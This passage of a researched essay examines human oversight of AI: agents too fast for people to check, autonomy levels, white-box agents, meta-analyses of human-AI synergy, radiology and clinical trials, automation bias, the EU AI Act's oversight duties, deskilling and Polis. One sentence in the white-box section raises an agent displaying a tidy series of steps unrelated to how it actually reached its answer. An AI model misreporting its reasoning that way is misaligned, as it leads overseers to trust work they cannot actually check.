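The Boeing crashes are also a problem for this part of the framework, because the Federal Aviation Administration, which Shneiderman gives as an example of a trusted outside body, had certified the 737 MAX. An outside body is much less useful if it doesn't fully understand what the builder has automated. A review board inside a company is similarly limited, because it can only review the near misses that staff notice and report.

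### When the machine is faster than the person

The framework is harder to apply to AI agents than to pumps. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* revises its author's earlier advice that companies keep a person in the loop and have a kill switch. It argues that this is impossible where it matters most, because people can't keep up with the speed of the most advanced agents, the volume of data they use or their dealings with other agents. If an agent took 2,000 actions an hour and a person needed ten seconds to check each one, checking an hour of the agent's work would take more than five and a half hours.

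When agents act too fast for people to judge each action, more automation again seems to mean less human control. Shneiderman accepts this trade-off for airbags and defensive weapons, which leave no time for human intervention. He treats them as a special region of his diagram of automation and human control, but fast agents could make that region much larger.

People can still control a fast system by limiting beforehand how much money it may spend or which files it may change, and sometimes by undoing what it did. Shneiderman notes that high-frequency trading programs have caused losses of billions of dollars in minutes, but that market managers can often repair the damage with adequate logs of the trades. Other harms, such as a fatal dose of morphine, are irreversible. So whether automation and control can rise together depends heavily on whether people can reverse the machine's actions.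 An agent that edits documents can be both very fast and easy to control if it keeps the old versions. People have to control an agent that sends payments to strangers mostly through limits set in advance.

The Mondaq article proposes moving people from "in" the loop to above it. A separate system would monitor the agents and turn their activity into warnings that a person could act on, as safety systems do in factories. This could work, but the article criticises AI laboratories for releasing powerful agents before the technology to control them was ready.

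*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies and policymakers tell users to review claims, double-check for mistakes and prevent harm, yet existing products offer almost nothing to help them do it. It also argues that long use of automated systems wears down the critical thinking that oversight requires. The paper calls on developers to treat the needs of the person overseeing an agent as seriously as the agent's capability, and on organisations to adopt routines that keep people's skills from fading. In July 2026, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Anthropic released a feature that helps Claude users see what they used AI for and how this shaped what they did. The feature may make people more thoughtful about relying on AI, but that is different from helping them catch an agent's mistake in time.

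In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. An auditor can take as long as the job needs but finds mistakes only after the agent has made them, while someone who steers can prevent mistakes but has to keep paying attention. A company that promises only "human oversight" has not said which of these it means.

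### Grading agents by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its running example shows the same agent at each level, handling the same request for a research report about generative AI in the United States.

An operator plans the work and stays in charge, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and divides up the work, perhaps keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for themselves, and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant comments on the plan, answers questions and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over. An approver mainly gives or withholds permission, and an observer watches.

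Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A simple program that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Lower levels suit work where mistakes have serious consequences and people who are trying to learn, such as a language student, who gains little if the agent does all the translating.

As in Sheridan and Verplank's list, the user's role shrinks at each step, but this scheme improves on the list by treating capability separately. Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high human control would roughly correspond to a very capable agent whose user is an operator or a collaborator.

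Under the scheme, an independent body would also issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers know how an agent behaves. These could mislead people, because the scheme counts other AI agents as users. An agent that consulted another agent before every step could be certified at a low level of autonomy even if no person took part. A certificate meant to reassure the public would need to show whether the user was human.

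### Agents that people can work with

An agent with little autonomy can still be a poor partner. It might stop every minute to ask for approval yet give its user no way to understand what it is doing. Human-computer interaction researchers have long wanted something better. The 2019 talk *Agency + Automation* criticised the focus on pure automation for giving up designs that enrich people's intellectual work.

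Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, turn that wish into a research agenda in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (October 2026). They accept that automation is sometimes good but think too much AI research is aimed at automating all human labour. They argue that collaboration raises technical problems that researchers pursuing automation tend to ignore.

One problem is how to build what Unger and Narayanan call white-box agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as well as the final result. This is difficult partly because models often learn from finished work. A model that trains on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but on none of the sketches and revisions behind them, may produce a new painting but can't explain the steps to a painter. Software is an exception, because public code repositories record how programmers built and changed their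 programs. Unger and Narayanan think this is a big reason why companies have concentrated on coding agents.

Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to produce finished machine code directly. Programmers would have no source code to read or edit, so the agents would replace them instead of amplifying what they can do. Unger and Narayanan think AI is in roughly this position in law, medicine and many sciences, which have no large public record of people's working steps.

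Companies are already collecting such records, often to train agents that will replace the people they study. Unger and Narayanan call this paradoxical, since the same records could help white-box agents. It is also a serious problem for their plan, because collecting the records does not determine which kind of agent a company will build. A detailed record of how a lawyer reasons is just as useful for replacing the lawyer. An agent could also display a neat series of steps that had little to do with how it reached its answer, and a person who checked those steps would feel more confident than they should.

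Speed is another problem. If a colleague leaves the room for twenty minutes to think about your question, you are delegating rather than having a conversation. Users today have to choose between quick but superficial chatbots and thorough but slow agents. Unger and Narayanan want thorough agents that respond fast enough to keep people in flow, a state of absorption in which they forget time and tiredness. They say many programmers have lost this since they began supervising coding agents, and that some report overload and burnout. A solution may require changing almost everything, from how the model computes its answers to how it searches and uses tools.

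They hypothesise that better agents could increase flow, but the effect could go either way. A faster agent keeps the conversation going, but it also gives its user more to check each minute. Speed therefore helps most when the agent's steps are easy to understand at a glance, which makes the problem of white-box agents more urgent.

Unger and Narayanan also want people to steer agents continually while the agents work. Under delegation, a person gives an instruction and comes back later to check the result. They think someone present only at the start and finish is not really collaborating. Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Collaborative Partner*, find a related limitation in research on human-AI teams, where people and machines usually take turns and speak in complete, unambiguous sentences. People who work side by side interrupt each other, point at things and change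 their minds mid-sentence.

Some evidence favours delegation. John Horton and Peyman Shahidi studied when people should step in during an agent's work, and MIT IDE reports that they found it most efficient to group tasks together, with human input at the start and the end. This makes sense because a person's attention is scarce. Suppose each check takes five minutes and catching a mistake early saves an hour of rework. Checking along the way then saves time only if more than one check in twelve catches a mistake. The rate may be much lower on a routine job, which would make delegation the better choice, but it could be much higher on a new problem, where the person is still working out what they want.

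Unger and Narayanan also care about more than efficiency. A person who steers throughout may understand the result better and be more able to do the next job, and counting the minutes saved measures neither benefit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk given three months earlier, Narayanan (2026) described the long-term hope as human and AI "co-superintelligence". He and Unger call their research directions tentative and experimental, and some engineering problems remain to be solved.

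### Scoring people and machines together

Developers tend to improve what they measure, and most benchmarks measure how well an AI system works alone. In 2025 Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. *UpBench* (2025), which presents a labour-market benchmark for AI agents, describes the proposal as a way to measure augmentation, collaboration and how easily people can interpret a system.

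Scoring people and models together can reverse the ranking that two models get when tested alone. Suppose model A answers 86 of 100 questions correctly but gives no sign of which 14 are wrong. A person who can't tell either will accept every answer, so together they also score 86. Model B gets only 80 right alone, but it marks 25 answers as doubtful, including 15 of its 20 mistakes. The person rechecks those 25 and gets 20 of them right. Of the 75 unmarked answers, 70 are correct, so together they score 90. Developers who wanted to do well on the joint test would have a reason to make their models better at marking doubtful answers.

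Joint scores also have weaknesses. They cost more because evaluators have to recruit people, and they depend on who those people are. A model that helps a beginner a great deal may not help an expert at all. A joint score also doesn't show whether the person contributed. If an AI system scores 95 both alone and with a person, the person may have simply accepted every answer, perhaps out of automation bias, so evaluators need the separate scores as well. Better performance may not increase trust, either. *UpBench* cites research by Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), which found that letting people give a system feedback could reduce their trust in it even if its accuracy improved. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) is more optimistic, and describes the challenges of changing how the field evaluates AI as real but surmountable.

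### Control over what, and for whom

A person and a machine can also work together towards the wrong goal. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026), the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos describes a tool to help doctors choose antidepressants for patients who had already tried a couple of drugs without success. His colleague Finale Doshi-Velez had built a machine-learning system that suggested drugs, and the team worked on explanations for its suggestions, but the tool did not make the doctors more accurate.

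The team took several years to realise that they were solving the wrong problem. The doctors noticed that the tool drew their attention away from the patient. They needed a patient who understood the options and was committed to the treatment more than they needed a slightly better drug. The team decided that technology should instead help doctor and patient talk about the most promising drugs, their side effects and what the patient preferred. The old tool and the new idea have different purposes, but they could sit in the same place on Shneiderman's diagram, because both combine automated suggestions with a human decision and the diagram has no axis for purpose.

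Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, raises a more basic objection. She defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which a machine appears to do some human cognitive work, which includes abacuses and alarm clocks as well as chatbots. AI by this definition always involves people, so calling it human-centred rules nothing out. She also finds that people who use the term combine several aims. Some want to support human skills, while others treat human-level performance as the benchmark. A laboratory that wanted to match people at their jobs could therefore call its work human-centred, even though Siddarth and colleagues set out to oppose that goal.

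Guest suggests looking at how a technology affects people's thinking. It can enhance their skills, replace some of their work while leaving the skills intact, or displace the skills altogether. A calculator probably enhances the skills of an adult who already knows arithmetic. It lets a child who hasn't learned to add avoid learning, which is why schools keep it from beginners. The adult and the child have the same control over the same machine, so Shneiderman's axes do not distinguish between them. Shneiderman does want technology to support mastery, but a designer who looked only at the axes would miss the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues worry about. Elena Glassman, who founded a Harvard centre for human-centred AI with Gajos and others, similarly says that commercial products can feel magical in the moment but leave their users less skilled.

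Guest's criticism applies more to the label "human-centred" than to Shneiderman's framework. The framework rules out some designs, including a flight system that pilots don't know about and a consumer product that its user can't control. But a company can use the label without accepting any of the framework's requirements.

Elmqvist and colleagues want designers to share decisions with the people a system will affect, and they cite evidence that this seldom happens in AI. Delgado and colleagues analysed published research, interviewed practitioners and found that most participation came after developers had made the main decisions about how a system would work. Corbett and colleagues used Arnstein's ladder, a scale of participation that runs from manipulation to citizen control, and found that most projects informed or consulted people without giving them power. The antidepressant project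 partly fits this pattern, because the doctors changed its purpose only after the researchers had built the system.

Elmqvist and colleagues support the participatory approach, but they don't think any community process can realistically overcome the cost of training a foundation model, the kind of large general model on which others build. Training one can cost more than a billion dollars. They concentrate instead on systems that people adapt from such models for particular places, such as schools, farms and factories. Participation can also work beyond a single workplace. Nekoto and colleagues used it to build translation systems for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training. But a community that adapts a foundation model still inherits its maker's choices about data and values.

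It is easier to share decisions about a smaller machine, such as a morphine pump. Patients and nurses could have a say in the pump's hourly cap, and in who can read the record of refused requests, before the manufacturer decides.

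## Do people working with AI decide better than either does alone?

A doctor may diagnose more accurately with an AI than without one, but this doesn't show how well the AI would have done alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the doctor and the AI together have to outperform whichever of them is more accurate alone. Suppose a doctor is right 75 per cent of the time alone, and 80 per cent of the time with help from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time by itself. The AI improves the doctor's diagnoses, but patients would be better off with the AI alone.

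If Licklider was right that people and computers have complementary strengths, a person working with an AI should be able to do better than either does alone. A gain over the unaided person shows only that the AI is useful, which supporters of autonomous AI also believe.

### How often the person has to be right

Suppose a person and an AI each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The person is right on 800 and the AI on 900, and their errors are independent, so the AI is right 90% of the time whether or not the person is. They are both right on 0.8 × 900 = 720 cases and both wrong on 0.2 × 100 = 20. They disagree on the other 260, of which the AI is right on 180 and the person on 80.

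Now the person sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. When the two agree, the person has no reason to change anything, so the result depends on the 260 disagreements. To beat the AI's score of 900, the person must settle more than 180 of them correctly, or just over 69 per cent. A person who settles 60 per cent (156) correctly scores 876, which is 76 more than they would have scored alone but 24 fewer than the AI.

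A more accurate AI is harder for the pair to beat. If the AI is right on 980 cases, the two are both right on 784 and disagree on 212, and the AI is right on 196 of those. To do better than the AI alone, the person now has to settle over 92 per cent of the disagreements correctly. They must accept the AI's answer in nearly every disagreement and still notice the 16 cases in which they are right.

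Errors are often correlated in practice, because a blurred X-ray is difficult for a radiologist and a program alike. With the original scores of 800 and 900, the overlap between their mistakes changes both how much the pair could achieve and how hard it is to beat the AI:

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Share the person must settle correctly to beat the AI | Best possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
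| 0 | 300 | over 67% | 1,000 |
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | over 69% | 980 |
| 60 | 180 | over 78% | 940 |
| 100 | 100 | cannot beat it | 900 |

In the last row, the person gets wrong every case the AI gets wrong, so they cannot correct any of its mistakes. A person who makes different mistakes from the AI can therefore be a better partner than a more accurate person who makes the same ones.

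### Experiments on earlier systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most widely cited synthesis of the evidence, covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most people had used a chatbot. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched three databases and kept only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

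Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, a medium to large gain (g = 0.64). But they did slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

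The averages combine very different results. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One study in the synthesis tested people on several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. At recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone, little better than guessing, and 69 per cent with the AI. If people's and the AI's errors on the reviews were independent, people settled about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly and would have needed 69 per cent to match the AI alone.

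Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but it would mean that people are worst at overruling the AI on tasks where it outperforms them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human judgement will make up for weaknesses in very capable machines.

The results also differed between deciding and creating, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better (g = 0.19), but this gain came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Creative tasks may be easier to divide between a person and a machine because they often involve both an idea and a lot of routine work. In most of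 the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

Two common remedies made no significant difference. Pairs did no better when the AI explained its answers or stated how confident it was.

The loss may also have been shrinking by the end of the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed, on average, no clear effect in either direction. The figure for the gain over the unaided person may be too high, because the pattern of results suggested that journals were more likely to publish studies in which AI helped. Experiments that require the person and the AI each to do the task alone also leave out any task that neither can do without the other.

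### Experiments with generative AI

In October 2026 the same researchers published a second synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found almost the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

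The first synthesis raised hopes that generative AI would bring synergy, since it is good at creating things. The second shows no sign of synergy on average, but only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI working alone. Most researchers still test whether AI helps people but don't check whether it would have done better without them. The included papers also had to be peer-reviewed, which takes time, so many of the experiments probably used older models than those in use when the synthesis appeared.

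Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, as what they call a sanity check. An auditing agent using another company's model agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. This is encouraging, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. The new results also closely match those from 2024, which people compiled by hand, and this is a better reason to believe them.

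Pairs of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, compared with both the person alone and the better of the two alone. Pairs also showed a larger gain over the person alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

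*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why pairs of people and AI fall short. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied independently whether a radiologist saw an AI program's estimate of how likely each condition was, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program had not used. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average judgement of five specialists.

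The program alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history made them about 4 per cent more accurate. The radiologists did use the program's estimates, since seeing them narrowed the gap between their own estimates and the program's by 18 per cent. They became more accurate when the program predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

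Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the program's estimates too little weight compared with their own. They also treated those estimates as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The first mistake alone would only have wasted some of the program's value, but counting the same evidence twice can push a person towards the wrong answer, so extra information can do harm.

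The radiologists knew things that the program didn't. When the researchers used a statistical formula to combine each radiologist's unaided estimate with the program's, the result was more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists, while the program alone was more accurate than 78 per cent. But the radiologists could not combine the two effectively in their heads. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct their mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the program alone, and few to a radiologist with the program.

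Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, blame the tool's design. Its makers designed it to read scans the way a radiologist does, so it could not discuss a disagreement or take in a patient's history. The radiologist could only accept or reject its number. They write that the tool made diagnoses less accurate, but the August 2026 version of the study finds no significant change on average. Their criticism of the design is reasonable, and it raises the question of whether a system that can hold a conversation does better.

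### Doctors with a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in late 2023 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

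Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on diagnosis, and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The trial was small enough to have missed a modest benefit. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a real diagnosis. The researchers had also worked on the wording of the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

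The result also depends on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a similar trial in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do for a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. A question about treatment often has no single correct answer, so doctors can add a good suggestion from the machine to their own answer instead of choosing between the two. This resembles the finding in the 2024 synthesis that working with AI helped more with creating than with deciding.

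### Combining answers without a discussion

People and AI together fairly reliably outperform either alone when nobody has to decide whom to trust, such as when a formula combines their separate judgements. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, published in PNAS, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with the diagnoses of five language models, on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models or groups of models. The researchers attribute this to people and models making different errors. Doctors often knew the correct diagnosis when the models missed it.

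The doctors in the study made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers, although Autor and Manyika describe them as reviewing the AI's suggestions before giving a final answer. The method works because the doctors and the models answer independently, as in a majority vote among three doctors who have not copied one another.

The study is the best evidence here for collective intelligence, but it is weak evidence for pairing one doctor with a chatbot. It used lists of diagnoses from an average of about 19 doctors per case, and a clinic can rarely spare that many. A hospital using only one or two doctors would still need them to write down their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. A formula also produces the final diagnosis, so the doctors contribute to it but none of them makes the final decision, whereas Shneiderman wants a person to be in control.

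### Chess and the fading partner

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines, and concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone.

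Supporters of human-AI teams often repeat this story, but chess programs kept improving. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game within hours, given only its rules, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Players can still use computers in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move, and the great majority of games between the best players now end in draws. It is hard to show that the person adds anything beyond choosing the software and giving it time to run.

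As an AI becomes more accurate, a person can contribute less to joint decisions even if the person gets no worse. If the AI in the earlier example were right on 999 of its 1,000 decisions, a person who was right on 800 would need to settle more than 99.6 per cent of their disagreements correctly to do better than the AI alone, so the sensible course would be to stop overruling it.

Chess suits machines unusually well because both players can see the whole board and the rules are fixed and define what counts as winning. A radiologist, by contrast, may know something about the patient that is missing from the file, and patients differ over which risks they are willing to take. People should remain useful for longer where they have information the machine lacks or disagree about the goal. But the 2005 chess example shows that a successful partnership can be a stage on the way to automation,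 as Licklider suspected.

### Whether the person in the loop is judging at all

In many organisations someone approves a machine's output all day, and may start approving out of habit instead of trying to choose the better answer. This automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

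The radiologists in the mammography study gave the AI's suggestions too much weight, while those in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment gave them too little. The same person can make both mistakes. In the mammography study, wrong suggestions were presented as definite grades, and the radiologists had to notice the mistakes themselves. In the X-ray experiment, the program gave probabilities, and the radiologists were told how it had performed and saw fifty examples of its output. Telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, is therefore poor advice, because they need to know which answers to trust.

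Checking an AI's answers also takes time. Autor and Manyika point out that experts tend to use chatbots to try out ideas, while beginners often treat them as oracles and have no efficient way to verify the answers. A beginner who checks everything may end up saving no time.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. He concluded that the evidence does not support the assumption, behind many laws, that a person overseeing an algorithm will catch its mistakes. He also argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and shifts blame from the agency that bought it and the company that sold it to the official overseeing it.

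Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show by experiment that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. In the earlier example, the agency would have to measure how many disagreements its staff settle correctly. The effort is small compared with the harm from thousands of wrong decisions about benefits or bail.

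Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is more demanding than most oversight rules, requires makers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

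These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 answers part of Green's criticism because it puts duties on the system's maker as well as the person using it. But people can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. A bank could meet the requirements by training its staff and giving them a stop button, yet when staff disagreed with the machine, their final decisions could still be less accurate than the machine's own. Running Green's test would reveal this problem, unlike checking a list of features.

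Involving a person can still be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, some mistakes are rare but extremely costly. Suppose an AI is right on 980 of 1,000 cases, and a person corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes but wrongly overturns 30 of its correct decisions. The joint score falls to 960. If each corrected mistake would have cost £50,000 and each wrongly overturned decision costs £1,000, the person's corrections save £500,000 and their errors cost £30,000. An organisation can use this argument only if it knows which mistakes are costly and its staff catch enough of them. There may also be a right to have a person decide, or a need for someone to answer for the decision, and average accuracy doesn't settle either question.

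### Losing the skill to overrule

Even a skilled overseer may get worse after starting to work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

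The study was observational, so the fall of six percentage points may reflect changes in the patients or the doctors' workload rather than a loss of skill. A few months is also too short to show whether lost skill returns. The study does not establish how quickly doctors in general lose skill, but the possibility of such a large loss in a few months is a good reason to run a longer randomised trial.

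Relying on automation can leave people without the practice they need to take over from it. Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France Flight 447, drawing on the historian David Mindell's account. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. Reliance on the autopilot had left the crew with little recent experience of flying by hand. They faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages, and stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Lowering the nose and keeping the wings level, a routine technique, would have saved it.

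Loss of skill also makes it harder for a person to improve on the AI's decisions. If the person who was right on 800 cases slips to 700 while the AI stays at 900, they disagree on 340 cases, and the person must settle more than 79 per cent of them correctly to do better than the AI alone, up from 69. As the person gets worse, deferring to the AI makes more sense, which leaves them with even less practice. In work described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage of MIT argues more broadly that each time people delegate something to an agent, they choose which kinds of judgement they will go on practising. His argument is theoretical, but the colonoscopy study shows what it might look like in practice.

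### Whether training or better design can help

One reply is that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis. In a typical study, people had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never found out whether they had been right, which makes it hard to learn when to trust the AI's advice.

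Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.3), although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Explanations may make any answer more persuasive, and feedback may let people learn which explanations to trust. This could be why explanations made no difference overall in the original synthesis.

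The evidence is limited. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and none of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others to measure its effect. Berger and colleagues say such experiments are still needed. Feedback is also scarce in some of the jobs where it would matter most. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient, and a judge who refuses bail cannot learn what the defendant would have done if released.

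Designers can instead change what the AI gives people. Koon criticises systems that recommend an answer and then defend it, and favours tools that lay out the evidence for and against the options a person is considering. The person has to form a view before they can agree or disagree with anything. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial that took up the problem Goh and colleagues had found, using a version of GPT-4 customised to work with clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed a case separately, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. Clinicians who used it scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent for those with ordinary resources. These gains are much larger than the two points in the earlier trial, but the AI alone still scored higher, at 90 per cent.

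Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than improving how they communicate. A hospital could let a program clear the X-rays on which it is very confident and send the uncertain ones to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. The radiologist wouldn't have to weigh the program's opinion against their own, and would keep reading difficult scans unaided. The results of Agarwal and colleagues support this kind of arrangement, and the 2026 synthesis suggests the same. But the radiologist would lose practice on easy cases, which trainees need. They also couldn't catch the program's confident mistakes unless the hospital also sent them a random sample of the cases the program had cleared.

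Autor and Manyika prefer tools that keep people using the skills they need in an emergency. Their example is the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows speed, direction and pitch while the pilot flies the plane. If it fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when the plane lands itself. Autor and Manyika recommend such tools where full automation is out of reach or a human expert has to remain as a safeguard. They would leave gearboxes and lifts to machines, so their case for collaboration has the same limit as Licklider's.

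## Can AI help large groups of people think and decide together?

Unlike a diagnosis pooled from doctors and AI models, a public decision can't be checked against a correct answer, and people disagree about what they want as well as about the facts. If intelligence belongs mainly to groups, as Siddarth and colleagues argue, helping thousands of people understand one another should be one of the best uses of AI. The best-known tool for this is Polis, an open-source program that developers in Seattle started in 2012 and that became famous in Taiwan.

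### How Polis looks for agreement

In a Polis conversation, an organiser asks a question and writes some opening statements about it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 of these conversations and found a median of 23 opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add short statements but can't reply to other people's, which leaves little opportunity for trolling.

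The software then looks for people who vote alike. It starts with a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills the many gaps with estimates. It compresses the columns into two dimensions, so that each person becomes a point on a map and people with similar votes sit close together. It then sorts the points into two to five groups. The groups come only from these votes, so nobody has to say whether they drive a taxi or how they vote in elections. This is fairly simple machine learning and involves no language model.

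Polis gives the most prominence to statements that get high agreement in every group. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains the method in *Group Informed Consensus*. The software calculates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, then multiplies the shares together. Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and the software sorts them into a group of 80 and a group of 20.

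| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Total | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Statement B | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote by 74 to 70, but Polis ranks B far ahead. Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so even a small group can keep a statement from the top if its members are united against it.

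The ranking depends on where the software draws the boundary between groups. If it had instead found two groups of 50, with A's supporters spread evenly between them, A would have 74 per cent support in each and score 0.55. B would still score 0.49, so A would come first without anyone changing a vote. Such differences can arise in practice because Polis starts each round of grouping from the result of the last one, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from 112 conversations from scratch, he got a different number of groups in 42. He doesn't claim that his groupings are more correct. However, news reports often present the number of groups as a discovery about the public.

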